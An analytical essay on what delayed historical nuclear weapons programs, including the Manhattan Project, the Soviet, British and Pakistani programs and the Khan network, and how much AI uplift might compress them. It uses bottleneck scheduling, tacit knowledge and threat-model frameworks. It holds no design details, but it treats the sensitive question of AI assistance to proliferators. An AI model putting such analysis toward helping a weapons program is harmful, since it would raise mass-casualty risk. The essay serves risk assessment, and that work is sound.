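# What Slowed National Nuclear Weapons Programs, and How Much of It AI Could Speed Up

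## The four kinds of work in a nuclear weapons program

A nuclear weapons program includes the research, factories, workforce and sustained political support a country needs to acquire nuclear weapons. Ten states have built these weapons. Nine still have them (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea), and South Africa dismantled its own in the early 1990s. Specialists call the spread of nuclear weapons to new states or groups proliferation. Historians disagree about what slowed these programs. Some point to the industrial work of making the nuclear material, some to the skill of the workforce, and some to money and politics.

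That disagreement matters for estimating how much sooner a weapons program could finish if an AI system supplied expert knowledge on demand. Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports webinar remarks by Ian Stewart, who heads the Washington office of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. He said AI will not help states develop weapons they could not otherwise build. In his view, it cannot "magic up" fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs, and there is no evidence that language models can pass on practical skill. Even if he is right, AI could still speed up a program that would have succeeded without it. A state that could finish unaided in ten years might finish in eight with help. Estimating the time saved requires knowing which work took the years.

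### What the work consists of

Theoretical insight means knowing that a weapon is possible and understanding the physics behind it. This knowledge spreads quickly. Dennis gives an example in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. When the physicist Niels Bohr brought word of nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms, to the United States, Merle Tuve promptly demonstrated it at his observatory in Washington. Later programs have not had to discover the most valuable piece of insight, because everyone has known since 1945 that a weapon works.

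Engineering know-how is the ability to turn that understanding into things that work, and people learn much of it by practice. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime program that built the first bombs, badly underestimated it. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised his colleague Edward Teller against joining the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the design work there was too simple. The laboratory's workforce grew into the thousands, and a large share of it worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously (MacKenzie and Spinardi, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima).

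Materials production is the industrial work of making fissile material. Dennis writes that after a year of production, the United States had enough enriched uranium for only one bomb, the one it dropped on Hiroshima, and could not have had another uranium bomb before January 1946.

Organization covers deciding to build a weapon, then funding, staffing, managing and sustaining the program. President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee that accomplished little. On Dennis's account, real work began only when Vannevar Bush and the National Defense Research Committee arrived in June 1940, and even then Bush consulted three successive committees of the National Academy of Sciences before going back to the president. Roosevelt gave his first approval in October 1941, although the physics had been public for most of that time.

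### Why the hardest step may not be the slowest

Explaining what delayed this work requires the idea of a bottleneck, the step that sets a project's finishing date. Speeding up other steps gains little. *Best Practice 6*, scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses the last days of building a house as an example. The flooring takes six working days. The kitchen cabinets then take two days and the laundry-room cabinets take one, but fitters can do both rooms at the same time. Once both rooms are ready, the plumbing fixtures take three days. The job therefore takes 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 working days.

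The laundry room isn't part of that sum, so even if a fitter finished it in an hour, the house would still be ready on day 11. GAO calls the longest chain of steps the critical path, and the laundry room's spare day "float". If the fitters do the kitchen in half a day instead of two, the house is ready one day sooner, not a day and a half, because the plumber now has to wait for the laundry room, which has become the bottleneck.

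How difficult an activity is doesn't determine whether it delays the program. GAO warns managers that an important activity is not necessarily a critical one, and that something as mundane as training can hold up the finish. A design problem may need a country's best physicists and still add no time to the program, if they solve it while the factories are being built. In a hypothetical program, materials production takes five years and engineering, done at the same time, takes three. Cutting engineering to one year would not change the finish date, but cutting materials production to two years would bring it forward by two years, because engineering would still take three. The same reasoning can be written as a formula for the most a whole project can speed up when only part of it does.

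Real programs are more complicated than this, because steps feed back into one another and managers reorder them when one falls behind. The arithmetic is still useful for avoiding the common mistake of concluding that a program would have finished sooner just because AI does well at a task that was hard in 1944.

### Less time, less money, fewer failures

Compressing a step means shortening the calendar time it takes. Help can also make a step cheaper or less likely to fail without making it shorter. The fast fitter in the laundry room saves wages but no days. In the invented program, cutting two years from the engineering would save many salaries but leave the completion date unchanged. Conversely, a government in a hurry may spend more money to save time by paying for several approaches at once.

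Dennis argues that a lack of practical skill will probably not stop a weapons program, but that a program without it will tend to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. He calls this a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. In his account the three effects move together, because each failed attempt uses up money and the staff must do the work again. But the chance of failure can also change without affecting how long success takes. If help raised a program's chance of ever producing a weapon from one in four to one in two, the danger would increase greatly, yet the average time taken by the programs that succeed might stay the same. A study that looked only at finishing times would miss that increase in danger.

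### What can and cannot be written down

Much of the argument about AI depends on a distinction, drawn by the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, between knowledge that people can put into words and knowledge that they can't. As he put it, "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gave the example of a person who can ride a bicycle without being able to say how he keeps his balance, or while holding quite wrong ideas about it. He thought intellectual skills worked the same way. A textbook's list of symptoms, for example, is useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. Another of his examples comes from the history of the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognized the man only when he saw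 a film of him walking.

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and copy. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people gain by doing, and documents alone do not pass it on. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Some know-how is tacit only because nobody has recorded it, and a system that learns from records could in principle acquire it once someone does. The rest may be impossible to record. Polanyi granted that studies of motion can identify the separate movements in a skill, but argued that a learner who has mastered them all must still discover the knack of putting them together. Nobody has measured how much of the skill in a weapons program is merely unrecorded and how much cannot be recorded.

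The usual way to transfer tacit knowledge is to move the people who have it. In the 1930s many laboratories wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence had invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers on it, but Dennis reports that builders elsewhere often failed unless they had one of his students with them. Even Tuve, an outstanding experimenter, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron worked. Dennis also cites the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which the United States founded in 1952 as its second weapons laboratory, though this example is weaker evidence than it looks. Livermore's staff had access to all the explicit knowledge at Los Alamos and their first two tests failed, but, as Dennis says, they were trying to make weapons completely different from the ones Los Alamos made, rather than copy them.

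Which skills are tacit also changes over time. Dennis's example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which biologists use to copy DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers then standardized the method and built it into a machine, and a laboratory today needs only someone trained to use it. Companies now sell particle accelerators too, so a later program may be able to buy its way past a difficulty that held up a program in the 1940s. But MacKenzie and Spinardi observe that Iraq, among the most successful buyers of key equipment, still needed time to learn to operate what it had bought.

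### Measuring the help, and saying who gets it

Uplift is how much more someone can achieve with an AI system than with the tools they already had. The comparison is the whole point of the word. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express it as a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A value of 1 means the AI added nothing, and a value of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people could not do the task at all without the AI, the divisor is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability. The unaided group must have web search and ordinary documents, or the result will overstate how much the AI helps. Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition in which the AI works alone, to check whether the human contributed anything.

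The ratio measures performance on a task, not time saved in the program as a whole, so a U of 5 on a step with float doesn't make the program finish sooner. The baseline also depends on the user. A novice's alternative to the AI is a search engine, while a physicist at a national laboratory can ask a colleague, so the same model can give the novice a lot of uplift and the physicist hardly any.

That is why analysts write threat models, which describe who might cause harm, by what general route, and what stands in the way. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, asks AI developers to set out the actor, the chain of tasks leading to harm, the relevance of the model's abilities to each task, and the harm itself. Like the bottleneck argument, the guidance notes that a model often helps with only some tasks in the chain, and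 that existing barriers, such as controls on physical materials, may matter much more to the real risk.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, sorts actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. For nuclear weapons, actors differ so much in infrastructure that four types cover most of the differences that matter.

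Individuals and groups outside government have no nuclear industry, no territory of their own to build one on, and usually little money by the standards of these programs. A state without a nuclear industry has public funds and can assign people to the work, but may have few experts. Libya is the standard example. A foreign supplier apparently promised it a complete production system, and Dennis finds it "entirely unclear" who in Libya could have used one. A state with a civil nuclear industry starts much further along. In the 1950s, South Africa had scientists who understood the theory but did not yet know how to run a nuclear program. Carrigan writes that it sent people to American and European laboratories, and that five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The country later used its peaceful technology for weapons. States that already have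 nuclear weapons have done all four kinds of work before, and for them the question is how fast they can maintain, replace or add to what they have. Each type of actor is probably slowed by something different, so a single figure for the effect of AI would mean little.

### Gaps in the record

The evidence on all this is thinner than the size of the literature suggests, because much of it is secret. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment, which tested whether a few physicists without access to classified information could produce a credible weapon design. The documents the government has released about it are "heavily redacted", according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. Dennis qualifies his account of Pakistan with "if news reports can be trusted". Governments with full access to secrets have also misjudged other countries' programs.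 The United States ran its wartime program believing it was racing Germany, which had decided against a comparable effort at about the time Roosevelt gave his first approval.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the fullest case for the importance of tacit knowledge, and it relies partly on the recollections of weapons designers. Designers are best placed to say how much their judgment mattered, but they also have some reason to rate it highly.

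The ten completed programs were spread over six decades and differed in wealth, urgency, foreign help and existing industry all at once, and no statistical method can cleanly separate that many causes with ten cases. Programs that governments abandoned would help, but they leave fewer documents and fewer people eager to describe them. Iraq's is an exception, largely because Iraq lost a war. A history drawn mostly from successes will tend to understate whatever stopped the other programs. Organization is a likely example, since a program that collapses for lack of money or political will may never reach the technical problems. All ten states also built their first weapons before large language models existed, so their histories can show where the time went, but we can only infer how AI would have changed it.

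## The Manhattan Project: where the money, people and time went

The first nuclear weapons program is unusually well documented. The Army kept monthly records of its spending and hiring, and government historians later published the dates of the main decisions. By the end of 1945 the United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the bomb, a little under 1 percent of its spending on the whole war. Most of that money went to making fissile material. But more than half the time between the discovery of fission and the first bomb had passed before the government spent any large sum.

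### Money and people

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks the spending down by site, using the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, made enriched uranium. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium, and the laboratory at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs. The headcounts for Oak Ridge and Hanford come from Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, and the Los Alamos headcount comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

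| Site or purpose | Spending to end of 1945 | Share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | $1,188 million | 63% | about 20,000 builders at the peak at each of the two largest plants |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% | average workforce 22,500; construction camp of 45,000 in July 1944 |
| Raw and special materials | $103 million | 5% | |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% | several thousand staff |
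| Other research | $70 million | 4% | |
| Overhead and backup plants | $64 million | 3% | |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% | 125,310 at the peak |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together cost about 21 times as much as Los Alamos, though some of that money paid for headquarters, utilities and a research laboratory. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) estimates that about 80 percent of the project's spending went on plants for fissile material. He thinks secrecy is one reason the public remembers the project as a feat of physics. The government could safely publish the basic science in 1945 because physicists around the world already knew it, but it held back the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, tried to correct the public's impression that year, telling Congress that "if there had been only scientists,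 there also would be no atomic bomb".

The accounts list 73 percent of the spending as "plant" and the rest as "operations". Wellerstein guesses that "plant" means construction and other one-off costs. If so, most of the money went to building a system that could keep making bombs. In late July 1945 General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, expected to have about a dozen bombs by the end of the year. Brookings divides the total cost by the four bombs built by August and gets an average of $5 billion each in 1996 prices, but a fifth bomb would have cost far less.

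Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in about June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel history. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) points out that this figure greatly understates how many people worked on the project in total, because so many left and were replaced. Hanford's construction crews lost an average of 20 percent of their workers every month. DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran Hanford, interviewed more than 262,000 applicants there and hired more than 94,000 to maintain an average workforce of 22,500. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or one in every 250 Americans, had worked on the project by August 1945. This estimate is rough because he had to assume the same turnover rate for all sites and months.

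Los Alamos barely shows on the employment graph. The graph may undercount it, since the foreword to the Manhattan District history's personnel volume states that the volume leaves the laboratory out. Any correction would be small, because according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the whole town had 6,000 residents by 1945, less than 5 percent of the project's peak workforce.

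### 1939 to 1942: deciding to build

News of nuclear fission reached the United States in January 1939, and Bohr described it to a conference in Washington on the 26th. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the Energy Department's official short history, American physicists saw the importance of the discovery at once, but nobody yet knew whether a bomb was possible. Enrico Fermi, who later led the first chain reaction experiment, thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb".

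Albert Einstein signed a letter of warning to President Roosevelt on August 2, 1939. Roosevelt heard its contents on October 11, and his Uranium Committee met ten days later. The committee's first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. For the rest of that year, university laboratories did most of the research, and private foundations paid for most of it. Vannevar Bush's National Defense Research Committee took over the work in June 1940, but its early priorities also included radar and anti-submarine warfare.

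In early 1941 Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, campaigned to speed up the research, and Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. Its first report, in May, gave no definite date for a bomb but ruled one out before 1945. The second, in July, found no immediate applications. Neither report gave Bush the evidence he wanted that the research would be useful in the coming war.

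The argument that persuaded Bush came from Britain. In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists working there, wrote a memorandum on the feasibility of a bomb, apparently in a few days. A British committee built on their work, and in July 1941 Bush received its conclusion that a bomb could be ready in about two years. He took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9 without waiting for the Academy's third report. The argument took about fifteen months to reach Bush in a form that persuaded him, even though American scientists had been in touch with the British committee since the autumn of 1940. The president's approval then took less than three months. The delay up to this point was partly a lack of theoretical insight and partly a failure of organization, because the insight existed but had not reached the people who could act on it.

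In October 1941 Roosevelt approved only research. Bush was to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, and to come back before starting production. Two months later the United States was at war, and money stopped being a constraint. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders could not tell which of four methods for making fissile material was best, so they recommended pushing ahead with all four. In June Roosevelt gave construction to the Army.

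The delay over the following summer was almost purely organizational. Colonel James Marshall, the first Army officer in charge, was cautious and put off buying the Tennessee site to study it further, while the scientists pressed him to buy it. The project also could not get a high enough priority for scarce materials. Groves replaced Marshall on September 17, and within two days he had moved to acquire the site and had secured a higher priority.

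Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on December 2, 1942, which settled the largest open question in the physics. The day before, Groves had already told DuPont to begin designing and building the factories. Roosevelt approved the full production program, with $500 million, on December 28, almost four years after Bohr's announcement of the discovery of fission.

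### 1943 to 1945: building the plants

Groves, who had built the Pentagon, managed the bomb project on the principle that time was worth more than money. In October 1942 he gave the Chicago scientists a week to settle on a design for the plutonium plant. He told them that even a wrong decision was better than none, and that they should pursue more than one design if no single one stood out. His officer at Hanford settled land lawsuits out of court to avoid waiting for judgments. Groves went straight from laboratory research to full-size uranium plants, without the usual pilot stage.

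Skipping the pilot stage led to delays. In January 1943 Groves demanded that the first unit of one uranium plant be running by July 1. It started up in the autumn, and in December he had to shut it down because of faulty equipment. Operators also made frequent mistakes. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A second uranium plant, the project's most expensive at $512 million, was delayed by a component that manufacturers could not make well enough, and it began production only in March 1945. A pilot plant would have exposed some of these faults earlier, but building one would also have taken time, and nobody can now work out whether skipping it saved time overall.

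Hanford ran short of people and drawings. In the summer of 1943 DuPont stopped work on one group of buildings and moved its workers to the first reactor, which started up in September 1944. Los Alamos received its first plutonium on February 2, 1945, and tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert on July 16.

Materials production was the bottleneck through most of this period. It was late largely because the builders lacked engineering know-how and were still learning to run machinery that had never existed at that size. The four kinds of work overlapped at Oak Ridge.

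The people designing the bomb also underestimated the engineering. Wigner thought the job at Los Alamos would be too easy, and Dennis reports that the project's theorists also expected the device to be simple to build, and that some told younger colleagues the problem would be solved once there was enough material. When Groves and Oppenheimer chose the site in November 1942, the planners did not expect a large community there. The laboratory outgrew those plans, and Oppenheimer had to reorganize it in July 1944.

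This mistake could have delayed the project considerably. If Groves had believed the theorists, he might have opened the laboratory only when material was nearly available, perhaps in late 1944, and the first bomb would almost certainly have come later. Instead, design work began in April 1943, 22 months before the first plutonium arrived, which was early enough to offset most of the error.

### Why spending is a poor guide to delay

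By the end of 1942 the Manhattan District, the Army's organization for the project, had spent $16 million, about 1 percent of what it would spend by July 1945. Yet 47 of the roughly 77 months between Bohr's announcement and the test, about three-fifths, had already passed. The spending figures are the official history's monthly totals, which Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, posted in a comment under Wellerstein's article on the workforce. They leave out research money that went through the civilian committees, so the true share is somewhat higher, but even a large correction would leave it far below three-fifths.

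Building factories side by side adds their costs together but not their construction times. Oak Ridge, which made the uranium, cost three times as much as Hanford, which made the plutonium. The plutonium test took place on July 16 and the uranium bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6, so the two sites' first bombs were ready within about three weeks of each other. Los Alamos accounted for only 4 percent of the spending, but it worked for 27 months before the test, nearly as long as the plants took to build and start.

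A high cost can also mean that a project spent money to avoid a delay. Groves paid for several methods at once so that the failure of one would not stop the project. He spent $27 million on one set of backup plants, but the delay they were meant to guard against did not happen, and the project never used their material on a large scale during the war.

Materials production accounted for 80 percent of the cost but a smaller share of the time. About two and a half of the six and a half years passed between Roosevelt's approval of the plants and the test. Halving that whole period would have saved 15 months, or roughly a fifth of the total, if Los Alamos had been able to keep up.

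### Did material or indecision set the date?

The case that the supply of fissile material set the date is strongest for the uranium bomb, whose designers had finished and were waiting for enriched uranium. In August 1944 Bush told the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, that a uranium bomb would almost certainly be ready by August 1, 1945, and he was right to within days. The United States used the bomb without testing it first, a decision Dennis attributes to the shortage of enriched uranium.

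The plutonium bomb is a less clear case. Five and a half months passed between Hanford's first plutonium delivery and the test. Los Alamos spent some of that time waiting for Hanford to produce enough, but it was also still solving engineering problems, and Dennis writes that its staff remained unsure the device would work. If Hanford had delivered three months earlier, Los Alamos might not have been ready. By then, plutonium supply and engineering were probably both close to limiting how soon the test could happen, so speeding up only one would have saved little time.

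However, the project lost time at the start. Two years passed between the Uranium Committee's first meeting and Roosevelt's approval of serious research, and almost another year passed before Groves took charge. Popp and colleagues count about three years from the project's formal start in August 1942 to its first four bombs, and about three years of groundwork before that. They think a well-organized and well-funded program could have finished the groundwork much faster, since small groups did much of it on their own initiative. Their main example is the Frisch and Peierls memorandum, but one quick memorandum is weak evidence that all three years of work could have been shortened that much. Other parts of the groundwork needed experiments, some of which depended on earlier ones. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley did not discover plutonium until February 1941, so no amount of funding would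 have let anyone plan a plutonium factory in 1939.

The two explanations are compatible. Nobody could build the plants until someone decided to, so a month saved on either the decision or the construction could have brought the bomb a month closer. But the delay in deciding was probably easier to shorten. From 1943 the project had the president's backing, nearly unlimited money and a manager who had already traded cost for speed wherever he could. The delays before then were more ordinary, such as a report that took too long to cross the Atlantic and a site that nobody would approve. A government that knew what it wanted in 1940 could have saved a year or more, but it is hard to see what would have cut a year from building Oak Ridge and Hanford.

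### What better theory would have gained

If the American government had understood in the spring of 1940 what it learned from the British in July 1941, it might have decided to build a bomb up to 15 months earlier. That is an upper limit, because the country was then at peace, the armed services had shown little interest in a weapon, and the money became available only because of the war.

Germany is a useful comparison because it had able physicists but built no bomb. Popp and colleagues argue that German scientists never worked out how a bomb would function, and that nobody asked them for an assessment that the government could have based a decision on. They conclude that a German bomb program never began. Wellerstein thinks German understanding was not too far behind, but he considers it more important that Germany never came close to turning laboratory work into an industry. On either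 account, better theory could at most have given Germany a reason to start building factories.

Better theory had less to offer once the American plants were under construction, but it would still have had some value. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much fissile material as earlier estimates, and within two months Groves decided to double the size of one of the uranium plants. With the right estimate a year earlier, he could have ordered the larger plant from the beginning and might have saved some months. Knowing in advance which production methods would work best would also have spared him the cost of the others, but because he pursued them side by side, much of the saving would have been in money rather than time. Even with better theory, the project would still have had to train operators and replace the fifth of Hanford's builders who left each month.

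The largest gain, then, would have come before 1942, from settling whether a bomb was possible at all, which every later program already knew.

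## Programs that were given secrets by others

Some later programs learned how an earlier program had built a bomb, through spies, returning colleagues or a friendly government. These cases are the closest historical comparison to an AI adviser, because each program suddenly gained expert explicit knowledge that it would otherwise have had to work out. All figures for how much time this saved are estimates, since nobody can observe how long the same program would have taken without the secrets.

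### The Soviet Union

The British report that persuaded Vannevar Bush in 1941 also reached Moscow that October, through a Soviet agent in London. Roosevelt acted on its findings the same month, but the Soviet government did nothing for almost a year. David Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote the standard history of the Soviet program, explains why in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). German troops were advancing on Moscow, and the report described a weapon that was years away. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, also feared a trap because the information seemed too good.

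In September 1942 Stalin ordered a research project, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. Kurchatov read the British report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. But few people were free to work on it during the war. Holloway estimates that the whole project had about a thousand people, perhaps fewer, in early 1945. Klaus Fuchs had been sending information from Los Alamos, but that May Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin started a crash program on August 20, two weeks after Hiroshima and nearly four years after the British report reached Moscow. So whatever time the secrets saved later, they did little to hurry the decision to build.

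The first Soviet test came on August 29, 1949. As Dennis points out, the Soviet Union had the American plans but still had to build an entire nuclear industry, which took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Kurchatov missed his original target of 1947 by two years, even though he knew more about the American program than any other outsider and Stalin had told him to spare no expense.

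Uranium was a large part of the problem. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that General Groves had secured 97 percent of the world's known supply. The Soviet government had barely looked for uranium on its own territory, and in August 1945 it did not know where the program's supply would come from. A Soviet search party had found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany after the surrender, and Kurchatov reportedly said it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors discovered large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. Holloway cites official figures for 1951 that show more than 600,000 people involved in the program, about half of them mining or searching for uranium. The Manhattan Project had spent only 5 percent of its money on raw and special materials.

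Gordin says a uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the competing needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviet program most. He says the physics "honestly wasn't too hard".

### How much time the spies saved

According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about Holloway's book, Soviet scientists would probably have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without help from spies. Counting from August 1945, the program would then have taken six or seven years instead of four, so spying cut the schedule by a third or a little more. A newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists gives a similar saving of about two years, "according to some estimates". Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can quantify the time saved, because Soviet scientists independently redid all the work. They had to redo it because they could not be sure Fuchs's description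 of the bomb was completely reliable, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

American forecasts from the time provide a rough check on how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted that another country could have a bomb by about 1951, two years later than the actual Soviet test in 1949. Gordin notes that none of the forecasts he examined explicitly allowed for Soviet spying. If Bethe and Seitz were right about everything else, spying accounts for the two-year difference. However, Gordin attributes the early Soviet success to Stalin's ability to force an impoverished country to put the bomb first, which few forecasters had taken into account. Two years therefore seems a generous estimate of the time espionage saved, since Stalin's priorities may explain some of the difference.

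Knowledge could have saved the Soviet program two years, even if uranium and industry were setting the pace, because it let physicists start designing the bomb before the factories were finished. They had no plutonium to examine when Fuchs sent them information about it, so they could not have found out its properties themselves. Their first production reactor began making plutonium only in June 1948. Without his reports, the design would probably have been unfinished when the plutonium arrived, and engineering would have become the bottleneck. Los Alamos had avoided the same delay by starting work 22 months before its first plutonium delivery.

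The intelligence also helped with choices about production. Kurchatov told a senior official that it had allowed the program to bypass "many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem". Wellerstein thinks the spies supplied some information about making fissile material, but that the Soviet engineers had to work out most of it themselves. They had trouble with both main methods. They had to shut down their first production reactor for a time, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

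Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that espionage had helped the Soviet scientists' confidence, but that their real problem was building the infrastructure. Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, an article from the laboratory's magazine, makes the stronger claim that three spies "enabled the Soviet success". Holloway's evidence supports a weaker claim. Two Soviet physicists had made their own estimate of how much material a bomb would need by 1941, and Holloway thinks their colleagues could have gone on without the spies, but more slowly. He also thinks Soviet physicists could make good use of the American secrets because they were already so advanced. A country without such physicists would have gained less from the same secrets.

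Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the atomic bomb, shows how wrong secrets can mislead a program. In 1948 Fuchs passed on American ideas about the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet government set up two groups to study it. Yakov Zeldovich's group received Fuchs's information, while Igor Tamm's did not. Tamm's group checked the Zeldovich group's calculations and concluded that the design would not work. Andrei Sakharov, one of the younger members of Tamm's group, then proposed the different approach that the Soviet Union tested in 1953. One episode with two groups is weaker evidence than an experiment, and Fuchs had faithfully reported what the Americans believed at the time. Still, his information led good physicists to pursue an unworkable design, and the program recovered partly because it had other good physicists who had not seen that information.

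### Britain and Livermore

British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos and brought home their experience, which was better than documents. Britain still didn't test its first bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. This suggests that a lack of people who had worked on a bomb was not the main obstacle to copying one.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had cut off British access to American information. Dennis adds that the British worried about the safety of the wartime bomb and so developed a slightly different device. They had to rebuild much of what the Manhattan Project had created, and in doing so they "invented anew" the tacit knowledge that the Americans already had. Dennis may be underrating the project's British veterans, since nobody knows how long Britain would have taken without them. But the comparison with the Soviet Union suggests that priority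 and resources mattered more than the form in which the secrets arrived. Stalin gave his bomb first claim on the country's resources, while Britain, nearly bankrupt after the war, did not give its own bomb the same priority.

The Livermore laboratory had neither problem. It had full access to what Los Alamos had written, and when its first two tests failed, it could still draw on the fissile material, money, test sites and working weapons industry of the United States. One of the explosions was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device.

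Livermore's early work is nearly a direct test of how much written knowledge helps, because its designers lacked little except experience, but they were not trying to copy a proven weapon. Soviet scientists knew less, but they were under pressure to be quick and chose to follow the American design, and their first test worked. Detailed records seem to help most when the recipient is willing to copy what they describe. The further the Livermore designers moved from weapons that Los Alamos had tested, the more they had to rely on judgment they had not yet had a chance to acquire. A program whose only aim is a first bomb has less reason to take that risk, so a well-informed copyist would probably do better than Livermore's failures suggest.

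### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan reportedly received about as much help as one country can give another. According to news reports that Dennis treats with caution, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints in 1982 and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. Dennis judges that this help had "minimal effect" on the speed of Pakistan's program, because Pakistani scientists still had to learn to build what the blueprints showed.

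The dates are consistent with Dennis's view but don't prove it. Pakistan is thought to have assembled its first weapon in 1990, about eight years after the gift. If the reports are right, Pakistan already had the material for a first bomb, so materials production could not have caused the delay. Engineering and organization could have, but a government can also put off assembling a weapon for diplomatic reasons, and Pakistan waited until 1998 to test one. Eight years is therefore an upper limit on how long the learning took, and Dennis does not estimate how long it would have taken without the blueprints.

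Pakistan later became a supplier. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had taken plans for enriching uranium from a European consortium, and from the late 1980s a network around him sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the network slowed proliferation, though some writers have called it a "Nuclear Wal-Mart" that sped it up.

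Montgomery's case begins with Pakistan. The stolen plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain the original designers' choices. Pakistan dropped its own approach to follow them and then had to change its other enrichment plans to match. Montgomery cites an estimate by the physicist Scott Kemp that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, against an average of two years for countries that developed their own. The comparison is not quite fair, since those countries had aimed at something less ambitious. Even so, a program can lose time by following advanced advice that it isn't equipped to carry out.

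The customers faced the same difficulties and were less able to overcome them. Khan said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Dennis adds that even if Libya had received the complete system it was promised, it would have depended on its supplier for every skill needed to use it. Libya also may not have been fully committed, since its leaders may have valued the program as a bargaining chip.

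Buying from a common supplier also made the customers easier to detect. Once intelligence agencies understood what one customer had bought, they knew what to look for in the others. By 2000 American and British agencies knew that Khan was supplying Libya, and their governments let the network operate only until it seemed dangerous. The network's exposure revealed parts of several programs at once, and governments tightened export controls.

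North Korea is the partial exception because it learned to make the technology itself, probably by 2009, which enlarged its arsenal. But its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, which it had not obtained through Khan, so Montgomery concludes that the network did not materially hasten that test.

His argument that the network exposed weapons programs is stronger than his argument that it slowed them. Intelligence agencies did learn a great deal from the network. But we can't tell whether it slowed Libya or Iran without knowing how fast they would have gone alone, and Libya might have got nowhere. Networks like Khan's may also be too unusual to generalize from. David Albright, who has long tracked illicit nuclear trade, told a Carnegie Endowment panel in 2010 that they are rare because they are hard to organize.

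### Does outside help raise the odds?

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a much larger set of cases. He recorded whether each of 156 countries had ever received "sensitive nuclear assistance" between 1945 and 2000. He uses the term for help designing and building a weapon, a significant quantity of fissile material, or help building the plants that make it. He then estimated how such assistance changed a country's hazard, the chance that a country without a weapon acquires one in a given year.

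In his statistical model, help multiplies the hazard by *e* raised to an estimated coefficient. For all countries, the coefficient was 2.093, which makes the hazard about 8.1 times as high. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programs, it was 1.478, which makes the hazard about 4.4 times as high. The second figure is more useful here because it compares only countries that were already trying to get weapons.

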